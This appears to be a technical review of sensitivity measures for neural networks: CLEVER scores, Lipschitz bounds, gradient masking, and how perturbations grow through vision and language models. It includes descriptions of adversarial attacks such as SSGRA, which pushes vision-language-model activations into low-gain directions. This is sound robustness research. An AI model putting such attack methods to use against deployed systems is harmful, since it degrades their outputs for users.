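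A staircase has no finite Lipschitz constant, so the theory behind CLEVER doesn't apply to it. Goodfellow therefore replaced each jump with a steep ramp, which makes the constant finite. If the ramps are narrow enough, the sample will still almost certainly miss them. Strictly speaking, rounding turns every function on a digital computer into a staircase. Even without a deliberate defence, a sigmoid unit can saturate so completely that its gradient rounds to zero. The CLEVER score doesn't show when this has happened, so someone who obtains a high score can't tell whether the network is robust or the estimate has failed.

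In their follow-up paper, Weng and colleagues answered that they intended CLEVER for designers who know how their network processes its input. Because the staircase's output h(x) is close to its input x, a designer who knows about the staircase can skip it when computing gradients and evaluate the gradient of the rest of the network at h(x). They tested this on a 121-layer ImageNet network with 100 images, using two transformations that block gradients: cutting each colour channel from 8 bits to 3, and JPEG compression. The average score against the runner-up class was 0.142 without a transformation, 0.102 with the colour reduction and 0.115 with JPEG compression, so neither transformation produced a falsely high score.

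They also pointed out that CLEVER uses logits, which avoids saturation in the final softmax, and that sampling around the image helps it escape small flat patches. These are good answers for masking that the evaluator knows about, but Goodfellow had already conceded that an informed user could remove the staircase. CLEVER can still fail without the evaluator noticing, because using logits does not fix a saturated unit in a hidden layer. A high score is good evidence only once something else has ruled out masking. That usually requires running attacks, including some that do not use gradients, which removes much of the advantage of an attack-independent score.

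### Global constants and layer norms

CLEVER needs half a million gradients for each image and rival class. Computing a single number for the whole network would take far less computation. One such number is the global Lipschitz constant, the largest gain anywhere in the input space. Researchers usually bound it by multiplying the norms (worst-case gains) of the layers.

Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018), in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*, distinguish the constant itself from this way of computing it. They found no fundamental obstacle to robust networks with a small global constant. In MNIST, 95% of the images are at least 4.06 away from every image of a different digit. There is therefore a function with a gain of at most 0.49 everywhere that labels all of those images correctly under any perturbation shorter than 2.03. But the function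 in their proof only measures distances to stored examples, so it would probably do badly on new images.

The product of layer norms is a much worse guide, even for the absolute value function |x|, whose slope is never steeper than 1. A network can compute |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. If the size of a vector is its largest absolute entry, the two layers have norms 1 and 2, so their product is 2. Huster and colleagues prove that no ReLU network can compute |x| with a smaller product. If a network's product is k, then along any line through its input space, the total change in slope plus the absolute value of the slope at each end is at most 2k. The slope of |x| changes by 2, from −1 to 1, and has absolute value 1 at each end, so the sum is 4 and k must be at least 2. Functions that change direction more often need an even larger product, although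 their steepest slope may still be 1.

Penalising the product therefore rules out many functions that are not actually sensitive. As Huster and colleagues strengthened this penalty on MNIST networks, the distance they could guarantee grew at first, then stopped growing while accuracy on unaltered images fell. Adding layers helped only a little.

Liang and Huang (2020), in *Large Norms of CNN Layers Do Not Hurt Adversarial Robustness*, examined the reasoning behind such penalties. It holds that large layer norms produce a large global Lipschitz constant, which produces large local constants around actual images, which lead to changed labels. They prove that either of the first two steps can fail. A network whose layers all have enormous norms can have a global constant of zero if the layers cancel one another. If the classes are far enough apart, a network can also be perfectly robust around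 every real image while its global constant is arbitrarily large, because the steep regions can lie where no images occur.

They also trained four convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with several methods that shrink layer norms, then attacked them with AutoAttack, a standard suite of four attacks. Robust accuracy is the share of images that a network still labels correctly under attack. A ResNet-18 trained without any of these methods had a robust accuracy of 37.0% against changes of at most 1/255 per pixel value. The strongest setting of ordinary weight decay reduced this to 28.2%, and the strongest setting of one of their own penalties reduced it to 20.0%. Some milder settings helped, and the best reached 43.2%. Against changes of 4/255 or more, robust accuracy was practically zero for all of these networks.

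Networks trained adversarially, on images that an attack had altered, were far more robust than ordinary networks, yet their layer norms were similar or larger. This is less surprising given that gain has no fixed scale, since larger weights can raise the gain and the margin together.

### Local constants and robust accuracy

Liang and Huang conclude that only the local constants matter. The direct evidence for this is favourable but limited. In *The robust way to stack and bag*, Tholeti and Kalyani (2022) estimated the average local constant of small MNIST networks and attacked them with projected gradient descent (PGD), which follows the gradient in many small steps. All the networks labelled about 98% or 99% of unaltered images correctly. Three convolutional networks had constants of 13.5, 4.6 and 2.5, and their accuracies under attack were 29%, 80% and 87%. Accuracy also rose as the constant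 fell in three fully connected networks, which had constants of 24.2, 18.6 and 12.5 and accuracies of 13%, 46% and 48%.

The relation does not hold across the two designs. The fully connected network, with a constant of 18.6, was more robust than the convolutional one, with 13.5. An ensemble of convolutional networks had a higher constant than the best single network, 3.3 against 2.5, but reached 95% accuracy under attack. These constants describe all the outputs together and leave out the margin, which may differ between designs.

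Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, provide a clearer case in which the local constant is misleading. They prove an upper limit on the local gradient that grows with the square root of a network's width, for networks whose weights stay close to their random starting values. Their measurements on trained networks showed that the gradient itself also generally grew with width, which the upper limit alone does not establish. They estimated the local constant as the largest gradient of the loss over ten attack steps.

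They separate robust accuracy into two requirements. The network must label the unaltered image correctly, and the label must be stable, meaning that it stays the same under attack. The table gives their results for CIFAR-10 networks of three widths, trained with TRADES, a form of adversarial training, at its usual setting.

| Relative width | Correct without attack | Stable under attack | Correct and stable |
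|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.3% | 69.3% | 47.8% |
| 5 | 84.4% | 68.3% | 54.5% |
| 10 | 84.9% | 67.3% | 54.2% |

As Wu and colleagues expected, the widest network has a larger local constant than the narrowest one and is slightly less stable. Yet its robust accuracy is more than six points higher. Dividing the last column by the first gives the share of correctly labeled images that remain correct under attack, which is 63% for the narrowest network and 64% for each of the other two. The narrowest network's extra stability comes from images that it labels incorrectly both with and without the attack. Most of the wider networks' advantage comes from their higher accuracy on clean images, so at least in this experiment there is little need for the explanation that Storm and colleagues suggested, the loss of exponent ridges.

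Wu and colleagues recommend training wide networks with a stronger penalty on unstable predictions. Tripling the penalty for the widest network raised stability to 72.0% and robust accuracy to 56.4%, while accuracy without an attack fell to 82.2%. Stability and robust accuracy do rise together in this comparison, where the architecture stays fixed.

Accuracy also complicates the results of Novak and colleagues. They found that the Jacobian norm is related to the cross-entropy loss even for individual test images, so it can help predict which unaltered images a network will get wrong. They also found that the norm changes drastically with distance from the training data. A network's average Jacobian norm therefore depends on which inputs are used to measure it, and an average over random inputs may be a poor guide to the norm on real photographs.

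### The role of these scores in recent work

Papers from 2025 and 2026 mostly use local Lipschitz constants to prove robustness guarantees. According to *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (2025), bounds on the global constant are usually too loose to be meaningful, and computing the local constant exactly is NP-complete and so impractical for large networks. Researchers therefore look for tighter upper bounds on the local constant. Unlike CLEVER's estimate, such a bound can't be too low, so no attack within the resulting distance can succeed, even if the network masks its gradients.

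*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) compares bounds of this kind with the share of actual attacks that succeed. It does this for perturbations of increasing size, using the bound for the surrounding region, and finds that the two correspond. But the comparison covers only two networks, and the more robust one was trained with a direct penalty on large derivatives. The result shows that the bounds are tight enough to reflect such training, but not how well they would rank networks that differ in other ways.

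Theory supports the link in one direction, from large gradients to adversarial examples. *Optimal estimates for the ℓᵖ-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (2025) describes a series of proofs that adversarial examples exist for random networks and for some trained ones. The key step in each is to show that the gradient at the input is large. These proofs concern specific kinds of network, and they do not imply that a network with a larger gradient is always easier to attack.

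Researchers now commonly compare models by attacking them. According to *Does Order Matter* (2026), AutoAttack is a usual choice because robustness depends heavily on what the attacker is allowed to do. The paper also describes CLEVER as a method that relates robustness to local Lipschitz estimation, and mentions later methods that compute tighter upper bounds.

### Low-gain directions in vision-language models

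These measures all quantify the largest gain. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Callies and colleagues (2026), in *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models*, instead locate a weakness in the directions with the smallest singular values, in models that take an image and a written question and reply in text. These singular values come from the weight matrices of individual layers, not from the end-to-end Jacobian.

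A weight matrix almost erases any activation that lies along its lowest singular directions. The SSGRA attack changes the pixels so that the activations entering selected layers lie as much as possible in those directions. It can also push the activations of every block away from their original values, as an earlier attack does, but for one model, Qwen2.5-VL, tuning reduced the weight of this part to zero.

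Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues asked each model what was shown in each of 100 ImageNet images. They allowed each pixel value to change by at most 0.002 to 0.005, gave every attack 1,000 optimisation steps, and measured how similar the new answer was to the original. On Qwen2.5-VL, SSGRA lowered BERTScore, a measure of similarity in meaning, by a further 7.9% to 19.7% compared with the best of six other attacks. The further reduction was at most 7.5% on LLaVA-1.5 and at most 0.8% on Gemma 3.

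They explain these differences by the number of nearly erased directions in each model, but their counts support this only in part. The smallest singular value is below 0.001 in 27.7% of LLaVA's layers, 24.9% of Qwen's and 12.2% of Gemma's, so LLaVA should have been the most affected. The share of layers whose largest singular value exceeds 10 ranks the models in the same order, at 19.4%, 18.8% and 11.3%, and three models are too few to tell which of the two measures explains the differences. An attack's advantage over other attacks shows how useful the method is, but it doesn't establish how easy a model is to attack overall, because the other attacks could work well on that model too.

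Two experiments within single models are more convincing. On Qwen2.5-VL, steering activations towards the lowest singular directions did much more damage than steering them towards the highest, which did only minor damage. The earlier attack, which has no term for singular directions, also moved activations towards the lowest ones in some of the feed-forward layers, though not in the attention layers.

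This is mostly consistent with the idea that attackers exploit high gain, although the two seem to conflict. Suppose a layer multiplies the first of two coordinates by 10 and the second by 0.001. The original activation is (1, 0), so the output is (10, 0). If an attacker adds 1 to the second coordinate, the output hardly changes. If the attacker instead replaces the activation with (0, 1), the output falls to (0, 0.001). The new activation lies entirely in the low-gain direction, but the perturbation that produces it, (−1, 1), has a gain of about 7 because it removes the signal from the high-gain direction.

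Normalisation can produce the same effect without a direct subtraction. If an attack adds a large component along a low-gain direction before RMSNorm, the normalisation shrinks the rest of the vector, including the part the next layer would have amplified.

The finding therefore counts mainly against scores that use the largest singular value of each weight matrix. These scores do not depend on where the activations lie, so they do not change when an attack moves the signal to a place where the layer will erase it. The gain from pixels to output does include this effect, since a tiny change to the image still has to produce a large change in the answer. A version of CLEVER for these models would need that end-to-end gain and a margin for a whole written answer, which a single pair of logits does not provide.

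## How perturbations grow through the layers of language models

A token's residual stream has the same number of dimensions after every layer of a language model, so researchers can track a perturbation's size from layer to layer. Three groups have reported results that appear to contradict one another. In *Cognitive Activation and Chaotic Dynamics in Large Language Models*, Li, Leng and colleagues (2025) report that shallow layers damp small changes and deep layers amplify them. Jaca and colleagues found that perturbations grew rapidly in the first few layers, stayed level in the middle and shrank at the end. In *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026) found that a change may vanish or appear to grow a millionfold, depending on its size. Much of the disagreement arises because the groups measured different things.

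| Study | Model | Where the perturbation enters | Size | Quantity tracked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Qwen2-14B, 40 layers | One activation of one token, at layer 10, 20, 30 or 39 | 0.01, or 1% of that activation | Change in each element of the next layer's output, divided by the perturbation |
| Jaca and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, 28 layers | Input vector of one token | About 0.00025 to 0.0005, with other sizes to test proportionality | Length of the perturbation after every layer |
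| Islam and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B | Input vectors, along chosen singular directions | From below 10⁻¹⁰ to 0.1 | Change in the final hidden state, divided by the perturbation |

### The quasi-Lyapunov exponent

Li and colleagues add a perturbation δₘ to the residual stream at layer m and call the resulting difference at a later layer δₙ. Their quasi-Lyapunov exponent is

λ = ln(|δₙ| / |δₘ|) / (n − m)

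for a very small δₘ. It differs from the finite-time Lyapunov exponent in that it can start partway through the network and follows one chosen perturbation, which need not be the worst one.

They gave the model the prompt "Cats are animals", changed one of the 5,120 activations of one token, and measured the effect only one layer later. They labelled an output element convergent if it changed by less than the original perturbation and divergent if it changed by more. Most elements were convergent when the perturbation entered in a shallow layer, but divergent ones became prominent in deep layers.

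This way of labelling can hide growth. If each of the 5,120 elements changes by 2% of the original perturbation's length, each is labelled convergent, yet the total change is 0.02 × √5120, or about 1.4 times that length. The maps also show only one prompt and one altered position for each type of perturbation. Li and colleagues say that the length of the residual stream followed the same pattern on other prompts, but they do not report checking the exponent on them.

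### Absolute and relative growth

The residual stream itself gets longer as layers add to it. Li and colleagues found that its length grew by a factor of about 1.32 per layer up to layer 9 and about 1.08 per layer from layer 10 to layer 38. A perturbation can therefore grow in absolute terms while becoming a smaller part of the vector that contains it:

relative growth = absolute growth ÷ growth of the stream

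Suppose a perturbation grows by a factor of 1.2 in every layer. In the early layers, the residual stream grows by a factor of 1.32 per layer, so the perturbation shrinks relative to the stream by a factor of 1.2/1.32, or 0.91. In the later layers, the stream grows by only 1.08 per layer, so the perturbation grows relative to it by a factor of 1.2/1.08, or 1.11. A relative exponent would therefore show convergence in the early layers and divergence in the later ones, even though the perturbation's absolute growth rate never changed.

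This does not explain the reported pattern, because the quasi-Lyapunov exponent measures a perturbation's absolute growth. A perturbation that grew at the same rate as the stream would have an exponent of about 0.27 in the early layers and 0.075 later, which is the reverse of what Li and colleagues report. The four layers they tested are also all at layer 10 or later, after the fast growth has ended.

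The growth of the residual stream should weaken the response of deep layers to a perturbation of fixed size. The stream's norm is about 4.7 times as large at layer 30 as at layer 10, so the normalisation step before each block shrinks the perturbation by that much more. If the divergence in deep layers is real, a stronger response from their weights is a more likely cause than the stream's growth.

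The 1% version was meant to correct for differences in activation size, but it does not measure relative growth either, because it rescales the perturbation and not the response. Its formula is also flawed because it makes the perturbation a small multiple of the whole activation vector, which changes the vector's length but not its direction. Normalisation removes this change from the input to each block's computation, and the residual connection carries it forward at its original size, so the exponent would be zero at every layer of every model of this design, apart from the effect of a tiny stabilising constant in the normalisation. Li and colleagues avoided this problem in practice because they rescaled only one activation.

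Budzinskiy, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Numerical stability analysis of large language models*, worked out how strongly a growing stream can restrain absolute growth. In their bound, the m-th attention or feed-forward block multiplies an existing error by at most

1 + χ/m^υ

where χ depends on the weights and υ describes how fast the stream grows with depth. Take 80 blocks and χ = 0.1. If the stream does not grow (υ = 0), an error could become about 2,000 times as large. If the stream's length grows with the square root of m, the limit falls to about 5, and if it grows in proportion to m, to about 1.6.

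Budzinskiy and colleagues compared this theory with GPT-2 XL by running the model on 100 texts in 32-bit arithmetic and again in more precise 64-bit arithmetic. The difference between the two runs is the accumulated rounding error. In the trained model, the absolute error grew exponentially but slowly. With the measured weights, χ was so large that they call their worst-case bound practically vacuous. Products of layer norms had the same problem in vision models.

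They also multiplied the output weights of every attention and feed-forward block by a constant. In a randomly initialised model, the absolute error grew in proportion to the constant, while the relative error followed the same course as before. The trained model behaved the same way, except for constants between about 2 and 5, where the residual stream itself grew differently. Two models may therefore differ in absolute gain only because their activations differ in scale. Similarly, dividing all logits by a constant changes the gain but not the decision boundary.

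### Early growth and late decline

Jaca and colleagues followed a perturbation through all the layers and measured its full length, so their profile is easier to interpret. They also computed the Jacobians of the individual parts of each layer. The worst-case gains of the feed-forward block and of attention were both above 1 in every layer. The feed-forward gain was highest towards the end of the network. The attention gain grew roughly with the square root of the number of tokens, so quadrupling the context length roughly doubles it. They repeated the layer-by-layer measurements on Phi-4-mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters, and found the same pattern.

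It may seem odd that perturbations shrink in the last layers when the feed-forward blocks there have the highest gain. But each block adds its response to the perturbation already in the stream. If the response to a perturbation of 1 is −0.6 in the same direction, only 0.4 remains, and the stronger the response, up to −1, the less is left. In general, a block with Jacobian J_F changes the squared length of a perturbation δ by

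|J_F δ|² + 2 δ · (J_F δ)

and the perturbation shrinks whenever the second term is negative enough to outweigh the first. Jaca and colleagues interpret the late decline as the model settling on a next token, though they did not test this explanation.

The decline does not rule out the divergence that Li and colleagues report in deep layers. By the time a perturbation to the input reaches layer 25, the earlier blocks have determined its direction. A perturbation inserted directly at layer 25 can point in any direction, including those that the remaining layers amplify. An attacker who controls only the prompt can perturb only the input, while one who can change activations can perturb layer 25 directly, so a single growth profile can't identify the most vulnerable layer for both.

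Jaca and colleagues found a nearly proportional response in the middle layers, with a fitted exponent of 0.993, which supports using Jacobians for perturbations of this size. Larger perturbations may change which token the model outputs, and very small ones can't be distinguished from rounding errors.

### Rounding errors and the three regimes

Computers store activations with limited precision. Near 0.01, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are about 10⁻⁹ apart, so adding 10⁻¹² usually leaves the stored value unchanged. Islam and colleagues found three regimes as they increased the size of a perturbation to the input vectors.

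When a perturbation is below a threshold size, every affected number rounds back to its old value and the final hidden state is bit-for-bit identical. For the prompt "The capital of France is", this threshold was around 10⁻¹⁰ in nearly all of the 4,096 singular directions, even though the singular values ranged from 615 to almost zero. These plateaus result from the limited precision with which computers store numbers. Other researchers have found much larger flat regions in activation space, where the trained network itself hardly responds to perturbations.

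Just above the threshold, a few input values round to a neighbouring number, and further rounding errors accumulate during the computation. The size of the change in the output then depends little on the direction of the perturbation. Perturbations of size 10⁻¹⁰ grew similarly along directions with very different singular values. Directions with high singular values produced larger responses than those with low ones only in the third regime, for example at a perturbation size of 0.1. When Islam and colleagues used 16-bit or 64-bit numbers instead, the boundaries between the regimes moved but the overall pattern remained.

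The same staircase explains their most striking figures. They increased the perturbation in tiny steps and, for each step, divided the change in the final hidden state by the size of the step. For Llama-3.1-8B, the median of these ratios was 0, while the mean was between about 4 million and 9 million. Suppose a sweep has 100 steps of 10⁻¹², and 99 of them change nothing while one moves the output by only 0.0003. That step's ratio is 300 million, so the mean is 3 million even though the median is 0. In the actual sweeps, the largest movement in each group of prompts was between about 0.0001 and 0.015.

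A mean in the millions therefore comes mostly from dividing a small jump by a far smaller step. The model's worst-case gain is much lower, at 615 for the France prompt. Any estimate of gain from two nearly identical inputs can have the same problem. In one test, a single estimate exceeded 900, which is impossible for a smooth function whose largest singular value is 615. When Islam and colleagues added small random perturbations and averaged over 100 runs, the estimate fell to about 600.

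Islam and colleagues also compared harmful requests from AdvBench with general questions from TruthfulQA. The mean instability was 2.6 times as high for the harmful requests on GPT-OSS-20B but less than half as high on Llama-3.1-8B, so harmful prompts are not consistently less stable. In both models, the set with the higher instability had the smaller average margin, but two comparisons are too few to establish a relationship. The GPT-OSS results also come from only 10 prompts per set, compared with 100 for Llama, and from different hardware. Islam and colleagues leave the connection between this kind of instability and vulnerability to attack for future work.

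Changes at the scale of rounding can alter the model's answer only if the top two tokens are almost tied. The France prompt normally has a clear leading token, so Islam and colleagues changed its input vectors until the two leading logits were nearly equal. They then varied the input across a grid, by up to 10⁻⁸ in two directions at once. The preferred token differed between about 16% of neighbouring pairs of grid points, and the grid broke up into roughly 800 separate patches. This happened even when one of the directions had a singular value close to zero.

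Attackers gain little from perturbations so small that rounding error dominates, because the effects are erratic and too small to overcome an ordinary margin. An attacker who can alter input vectors would choose a larger perturbation, for which the Jacobian is again a useful guide. Faulty hardware, however, can flip a bit, which can change a number by far more than rounding does.

### Whether "chaos" is the right word

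A system that applies the same rule repeatedly is chaotic if its states stay within a bounded region and never settle into a cycle, while nearby states separate at an average exponential rate however long the system runs. A single pass through a 28-layer transformer instead applies 28 different rules once each and then stops. A positive finite-time exponent for that pass shows only that the worst-case gain is greater than 1, which is also true of non-chaotic operations such as multiplying a number by 2.

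The term is easier to defend in the theory of random networks. Lesser and Chowdhury discard the first five layers and average the growth over the rest. This approximates a real limit, because all the layers come from the same distribution and a researcher can always add more. A trained language model has no such limit. Li and colleagues point out that its layers differ and are finite in number, but still conclude that language models are chaotic systems.

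Part of their evidence for chaos is an experiment on 11,528 multiple-choice questions. Accuracy fell by more than 20% when they set the 5% of activations with the smallest absolute values to zero in every layer. This shows a kind of fragility, since these activations usually contribute very little to a vector's length. But chaos concerns the effects of one small change to the starting state, and this experiment changed the activations again at every layer. "Amplification" is a more accurate term than "chaos" for what happens to a perturbation in a single pass.

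In *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, Jones (2026) built a loop to which the strict definition does apply. Normally a language model picks one token and continues from there. Jones instead averaged the input vectors of all possible next tokens, weighted by their probabilities, and fed the average back in at the same position after the same prompt. Each step therefore applies the same smooth function to a vector of fixed size.

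This loop's behaviour depends on the temperature and on the strength of a steering vector, a fixed vector that Jones added to the residual stream. In a scan of about 262,000 combinations of these settings for Qwen2.5-0.5B, 30% counted as chaotic, meaning they had a clearly positive exponent and no repeating cycle of up to 32 steps. Most of the others settled into repeating text. In a random sample of the chaotic cases, 74% were still chaotic after 100,000 steps. Because the weights were the same throughout, the model cannot be called chaotic or stable without specifying the loop and its settings.

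Jones also changed how the computer grouped the runs into batches, which affects only the rounding. The text changed in 173 of 192 chaotic loops and in 7 of 192 periodic ones. So the exponent distinguished runs that tiny disturbances can change from runs that usually withstand them. But Jones stresses that ordinary generation, in which the context gets longer with every token, is a different system.

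### Divergence over generated tokens

In ordinary generation, choosing a token discards most of a small perturbation's effect. If the most likely token stays the same, the model feeds back the same input vector as it would without the perturbation. The perturbation still affects later tokens only because they can attend to the altered prompt.

Jaca and colleagues generated text from pairs of slightly different input vectors, always choosing the most probable token. In about 90% of the pairs, both runs at first produced identical text, and the distance between their hidden states sometimes even shrank. Then one token differed, which changed the context for everything that followed, and the two texts quickly separated.

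An exponential curve usually fits such a jump poorly, so the researchers also counted how many tokens the two runs shared before they first differed. This count depends both on gain and on how soon the text reaches a point where the margin between two tokens is small enough for the surviving perturbation to change the choice. Two models with the same gain could diverge at very different times if one encounters more near-ties.

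Limiting how far back the model could attend confirmed that attention carries the perturbation forward. When each token could attend only to itself, the texts never diverged. With very short windows they diverged almost at once, because the altered prompt filled much of the window. With medium windows they often stayed identical, because the prompt left the window before it had changed a token. With long windows they diverged, but later than with very short ones.

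This kind of sensitivity makes a model's output hard to reproduce but does not make the model easy to exploit. A small random change may lead to a differently worded answer that is just as harmless. An attacker has to steer the text towards a particular kind of answer, and the time to the first different token does not show whether an attacker can do this.

### Where typos do their damage

Even an accurate growth profile may identify the wrong layers. Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, tested this with mathematical word problems that they corrupted with typos, scanning errors, stray spaces, wrong capitals, speech-like spellings and words that sound alike. The corruptions were random, so the results concern ordinary mistakes and not adversarial attacks. For five models of 3.8 to 9 billion parameters, the researchers measured three properties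 of each layer:

- **Sensitivity** is one minus the cosine similarity between the layer's average hidden state for the clean text and for the corrupted text. The cosine ignores the length of the vectors, so the growth of the stream does not inflate this measure.
- **Causality** comes from activation patching. The researchers took problems that the model solved only in their clean form, ran the corrupted version, and replaced one layer's hidden state with the one from the clean run. The score is the share of failures that this corrected.
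- **Repairability** is the gain in accuracy on corrupted problems after training a small adapter, a set of additional weights, in a window of layers around that point.

Patching all layers at once should correct nearly every failure. If it corrected fewer than 80% of a model's failures, Labiosa and colleagues treated that model's causality scores as unreliable. The table shows how sensitivity and causality correlated across layers.

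| Model | Where disturbance is greatest | Failures corrected by patching all layers | Correlation of sensitivity with causality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 | Early layers | 100% | −0.88 |
| Llama-3-8B | Late layers | 90% | −0.72 |
| Mistral-7B | Late layers | At most 65% | −0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Late layers | 67% | +0.03 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Early layers | 60% | +0.39 |

In the two models that passed the check, patching helped least in the layers where typos had disturbed the hidden state most. The correlations are strong but rest on little evidence, because neighbouring layers behave so similarly that each model provides only about three to five independent observations. In Llama-3, disturbance grows with depth while patching helps mainly in the early layers, and any two quantities with opposite trends would correlate negatively. The negative correlation in Phi-3.5 is puzzling. Labiosa and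 colleagues describe its disturbance as greatest in the early layers, and patching worked best in layers 1 to 8, which alone would suggest a positive correlation.

Still, none of the five models shows the strong positive correlation one would expect if the most disturbed layers were generally responsible for the failure. A large disturbance in a late layer may have begun as a small error in an early one, where correcting it would protect all the later layers.

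The adapters gave a third result, working best in the deepest window of layers in Llama-3, Phi-3.5 and Qwen2.5-7B, though in the last two the effect there was close to zero. In Llama-3, an adapter in layers 27 to 31 raised accuracy on corrupted problems by 1.1 percentage points, while one in layers 5 to 9 lowered it by 6.4. Adapters also change the model's computation on clean text, and Labiosa and colleagues found that early adapters disturbed the later layers most. They conclude that the layers that patching identifies are the worst places for a repair. Their results for Phi-3.5 do not quite support this, since adapters in layers 0 to 4 and 5 to 9 lowered accuracy by only 1.4 and 0.9 points, whereas one in layers 10 to 14 lowered it by 5.3.

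Sensitivity was somewhat more informative about individual inputs. In all five models, the problems that corruption caused the model to get wrong differed from those it still solved mainly in how much the corruption disturbed the deep layers. In Phi-3.5, the gap was about half a standard deviation for most kinds of corruption and nearly a full one for words that sound alike. But the disturbance in the final layer predicted failure only weakly by itself, and Labiosa and colleagues do not report whether adding it to the margin predicts failure better than the margin alone.

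Between models, the relationship was reversed. With three further kinds of typing error, the disturbance in the final layer was more than four times as large in Llama-3 as in Phi-3.5. Yet Llama-3 still solved 87% to 90% of the problems it had solved without the errors, and Phi-3.5 only 60% to 72%. Two models are too few to establish that more sensitive models are generally more robust, but ranking these two by hidden gain would have wrongly identified Llama-3 as the more fragile.

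## Flat regions around language-model activations

Jaca, Labiosa and their colleagues followed perturbations that were small or came from ordinary typos. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024), Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues made much larger ones, moving one prompt's activation all the way to another's. They report that the model's output often hardly changes at first, then changes abruptly, then hardly changes again, rather than shifting steadily from one result to the other.

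### From one prompt to another

Take the prompts "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in". Let A and B be their residual-stream vectors at the last token, just after the first layer. Janiak and colleagues ran the model on the first prompt but replaced A with

A + α(B − A)

for 50 evenly spaced values of α from 0 to 1. For each value they measured how far the final layer's activations had moved from those of the normal run. They divided this distance by its value at α = 1, so every curve ends at 1, and an even response gives a straight line with a slope of 1.

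For dissimilar prompts in Qwen2-0.5B, the curve stayed low, rose steeply and then levelled off. The difference between the logits of the two prompts' top tokens changed in a similar way, so the jump also affects the model's token prediction. The level parts of the curve correspond to flat regions, which are neighbourhoods in activation space where changes hardly affect the output.

For similar prompts, such as two that differ only in ending with "mist" or "dust", the curve was close to a straight line. Janiak and colleagues conclude that similar prompts share a flat region. However, their larger sample suggests that, at least for activations this early in the model, the curve may simply depend on whether the prompts end in the same token. Pairs whose slope never exceeded 1.2 consistently ended in the same token, even when the rest of the text had nothing in common, while pairs with slopes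 above 10 ended in different tokens.

Flat regions develop during training. In untrained models, the median curve for 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts was nearly straight. It became steeper as training progressed, and the steepening levelled off earlier in a model with 1 billion parameters than in one with 7 billion. Larger models also had sharper borders in both families tested, OLMo and Qwen2. But because every curve ends at 1, these results don't show whether larger models have a lower absolute gain inside their flat regions.

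Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus*, traced the borders to the feed-forward blocks of GPT-2 Large. When they held the output of these blocks constant along the path, the flat regions disappeared, but doing the same to attention had little effect. The borders sharpened gradually over successive layers. The Frobenius norms of the feed-forward Jacobians were low in the flat regions and spiked at the border. This pattern resembles the ridges that Storm and colleagues found in small classifiers.

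### Which directions leave the region first

The width of a flat region depends on the direction of the perturbation. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, rotated activations in random directions without changing their length. The output probabilities barely changed until the rotation reached about 40°, which moves the activation by 68% of its length. Artificial activations drawn from a normal distribution had no such flat region.

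Part of this flatness comes from the measure. Heimersheim and Mendel used the KL divergence, which compares two probability distributions and has its minimum, zero, when they are identical. In any smooth model, it therefore grows with the square of the perturbation at first, so the curve starts flat. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024), Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues instead measured the distance between final-layer activations. With this measure, the plateau was a straight line with a low slope, followed by a sharp rise. The rise was steepest at a perturbation length of about 21 towards another real activation and 26 towards a random one, compared with a typical activation length of 56.

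Real directions seemed more sensitive than random ones, but the size of the difference depends on which random directions are used as the baseline. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) introduced a better baseline, and Heimersheim afterward expressed less confidence in the original result.

*Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) introduces a test that depends less on this choice. The test concerns features, the concepts that a model is thought to represent as directions in activation space. A model may store more features than it has dimensions. The features then overlap, and each active feature slightly activates others. In theory, a model that computes with such features has to suppress this interference while letting real features through, so it should respond more strongly to a pure feature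 direction than to a mixture of two such directions.

To test this, they rotated an activation a towards a perpendicular direction d of length 1:

a(θ) = cos θ · a + sin θ · |a| · d

They applied the rotation at layer 2, took the median response at the second-to-last layer over 30 short texts, and recorded the angle at which it first crossed a threshold. For each pair of directions, the threshold was half the smaller of the two maximum responses. They then repeated the measurement for mixtures of the two directions and fitted the exponent p in

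(sin θ · cos φ / sin θ₁)ᵖ + (sin θ · sin φ / sin θ₂)ᵖ = 1

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the threshold angles for the pure directions, θ is the threshold angle for the mixture, and φ sets the proportions of the mixture. If p = 2, the model does not favour the pure directions over their mixtures. If p is greater than 2, mixtures need a larger rotation. The table gives the results for Gemma-2-9B.

| Directions | Mean p | 95% confidence interval |
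|---|---|---|
| Differences between matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home" | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 |
| Directions from a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to split activations into features | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 |
| Directions found by searching for the largest later effect | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 |
| Principal components, along which activations vary most | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 |
| Differences between randomly paired activations | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 |
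| Random directions | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 |

The result for matched prompts also held in five other models. The main model here was from the Gemma family, which Janiak and colleagues had named as an exception to their findings.

The effect is consistent but small. The median exponent for matched prompts is 2.3. At that value, an equal mixture of two equally sensitive directions has to go only about 5% further than either direction alone, measured by the sine of the angle. If each direction had a completely independent threshold, the figure would be 41%. Differences in sensitivity between individual directions matter far more to an attacker. The most responsive directions were up to 70 times as sensitive as the least responsive, measured by KL divergence.

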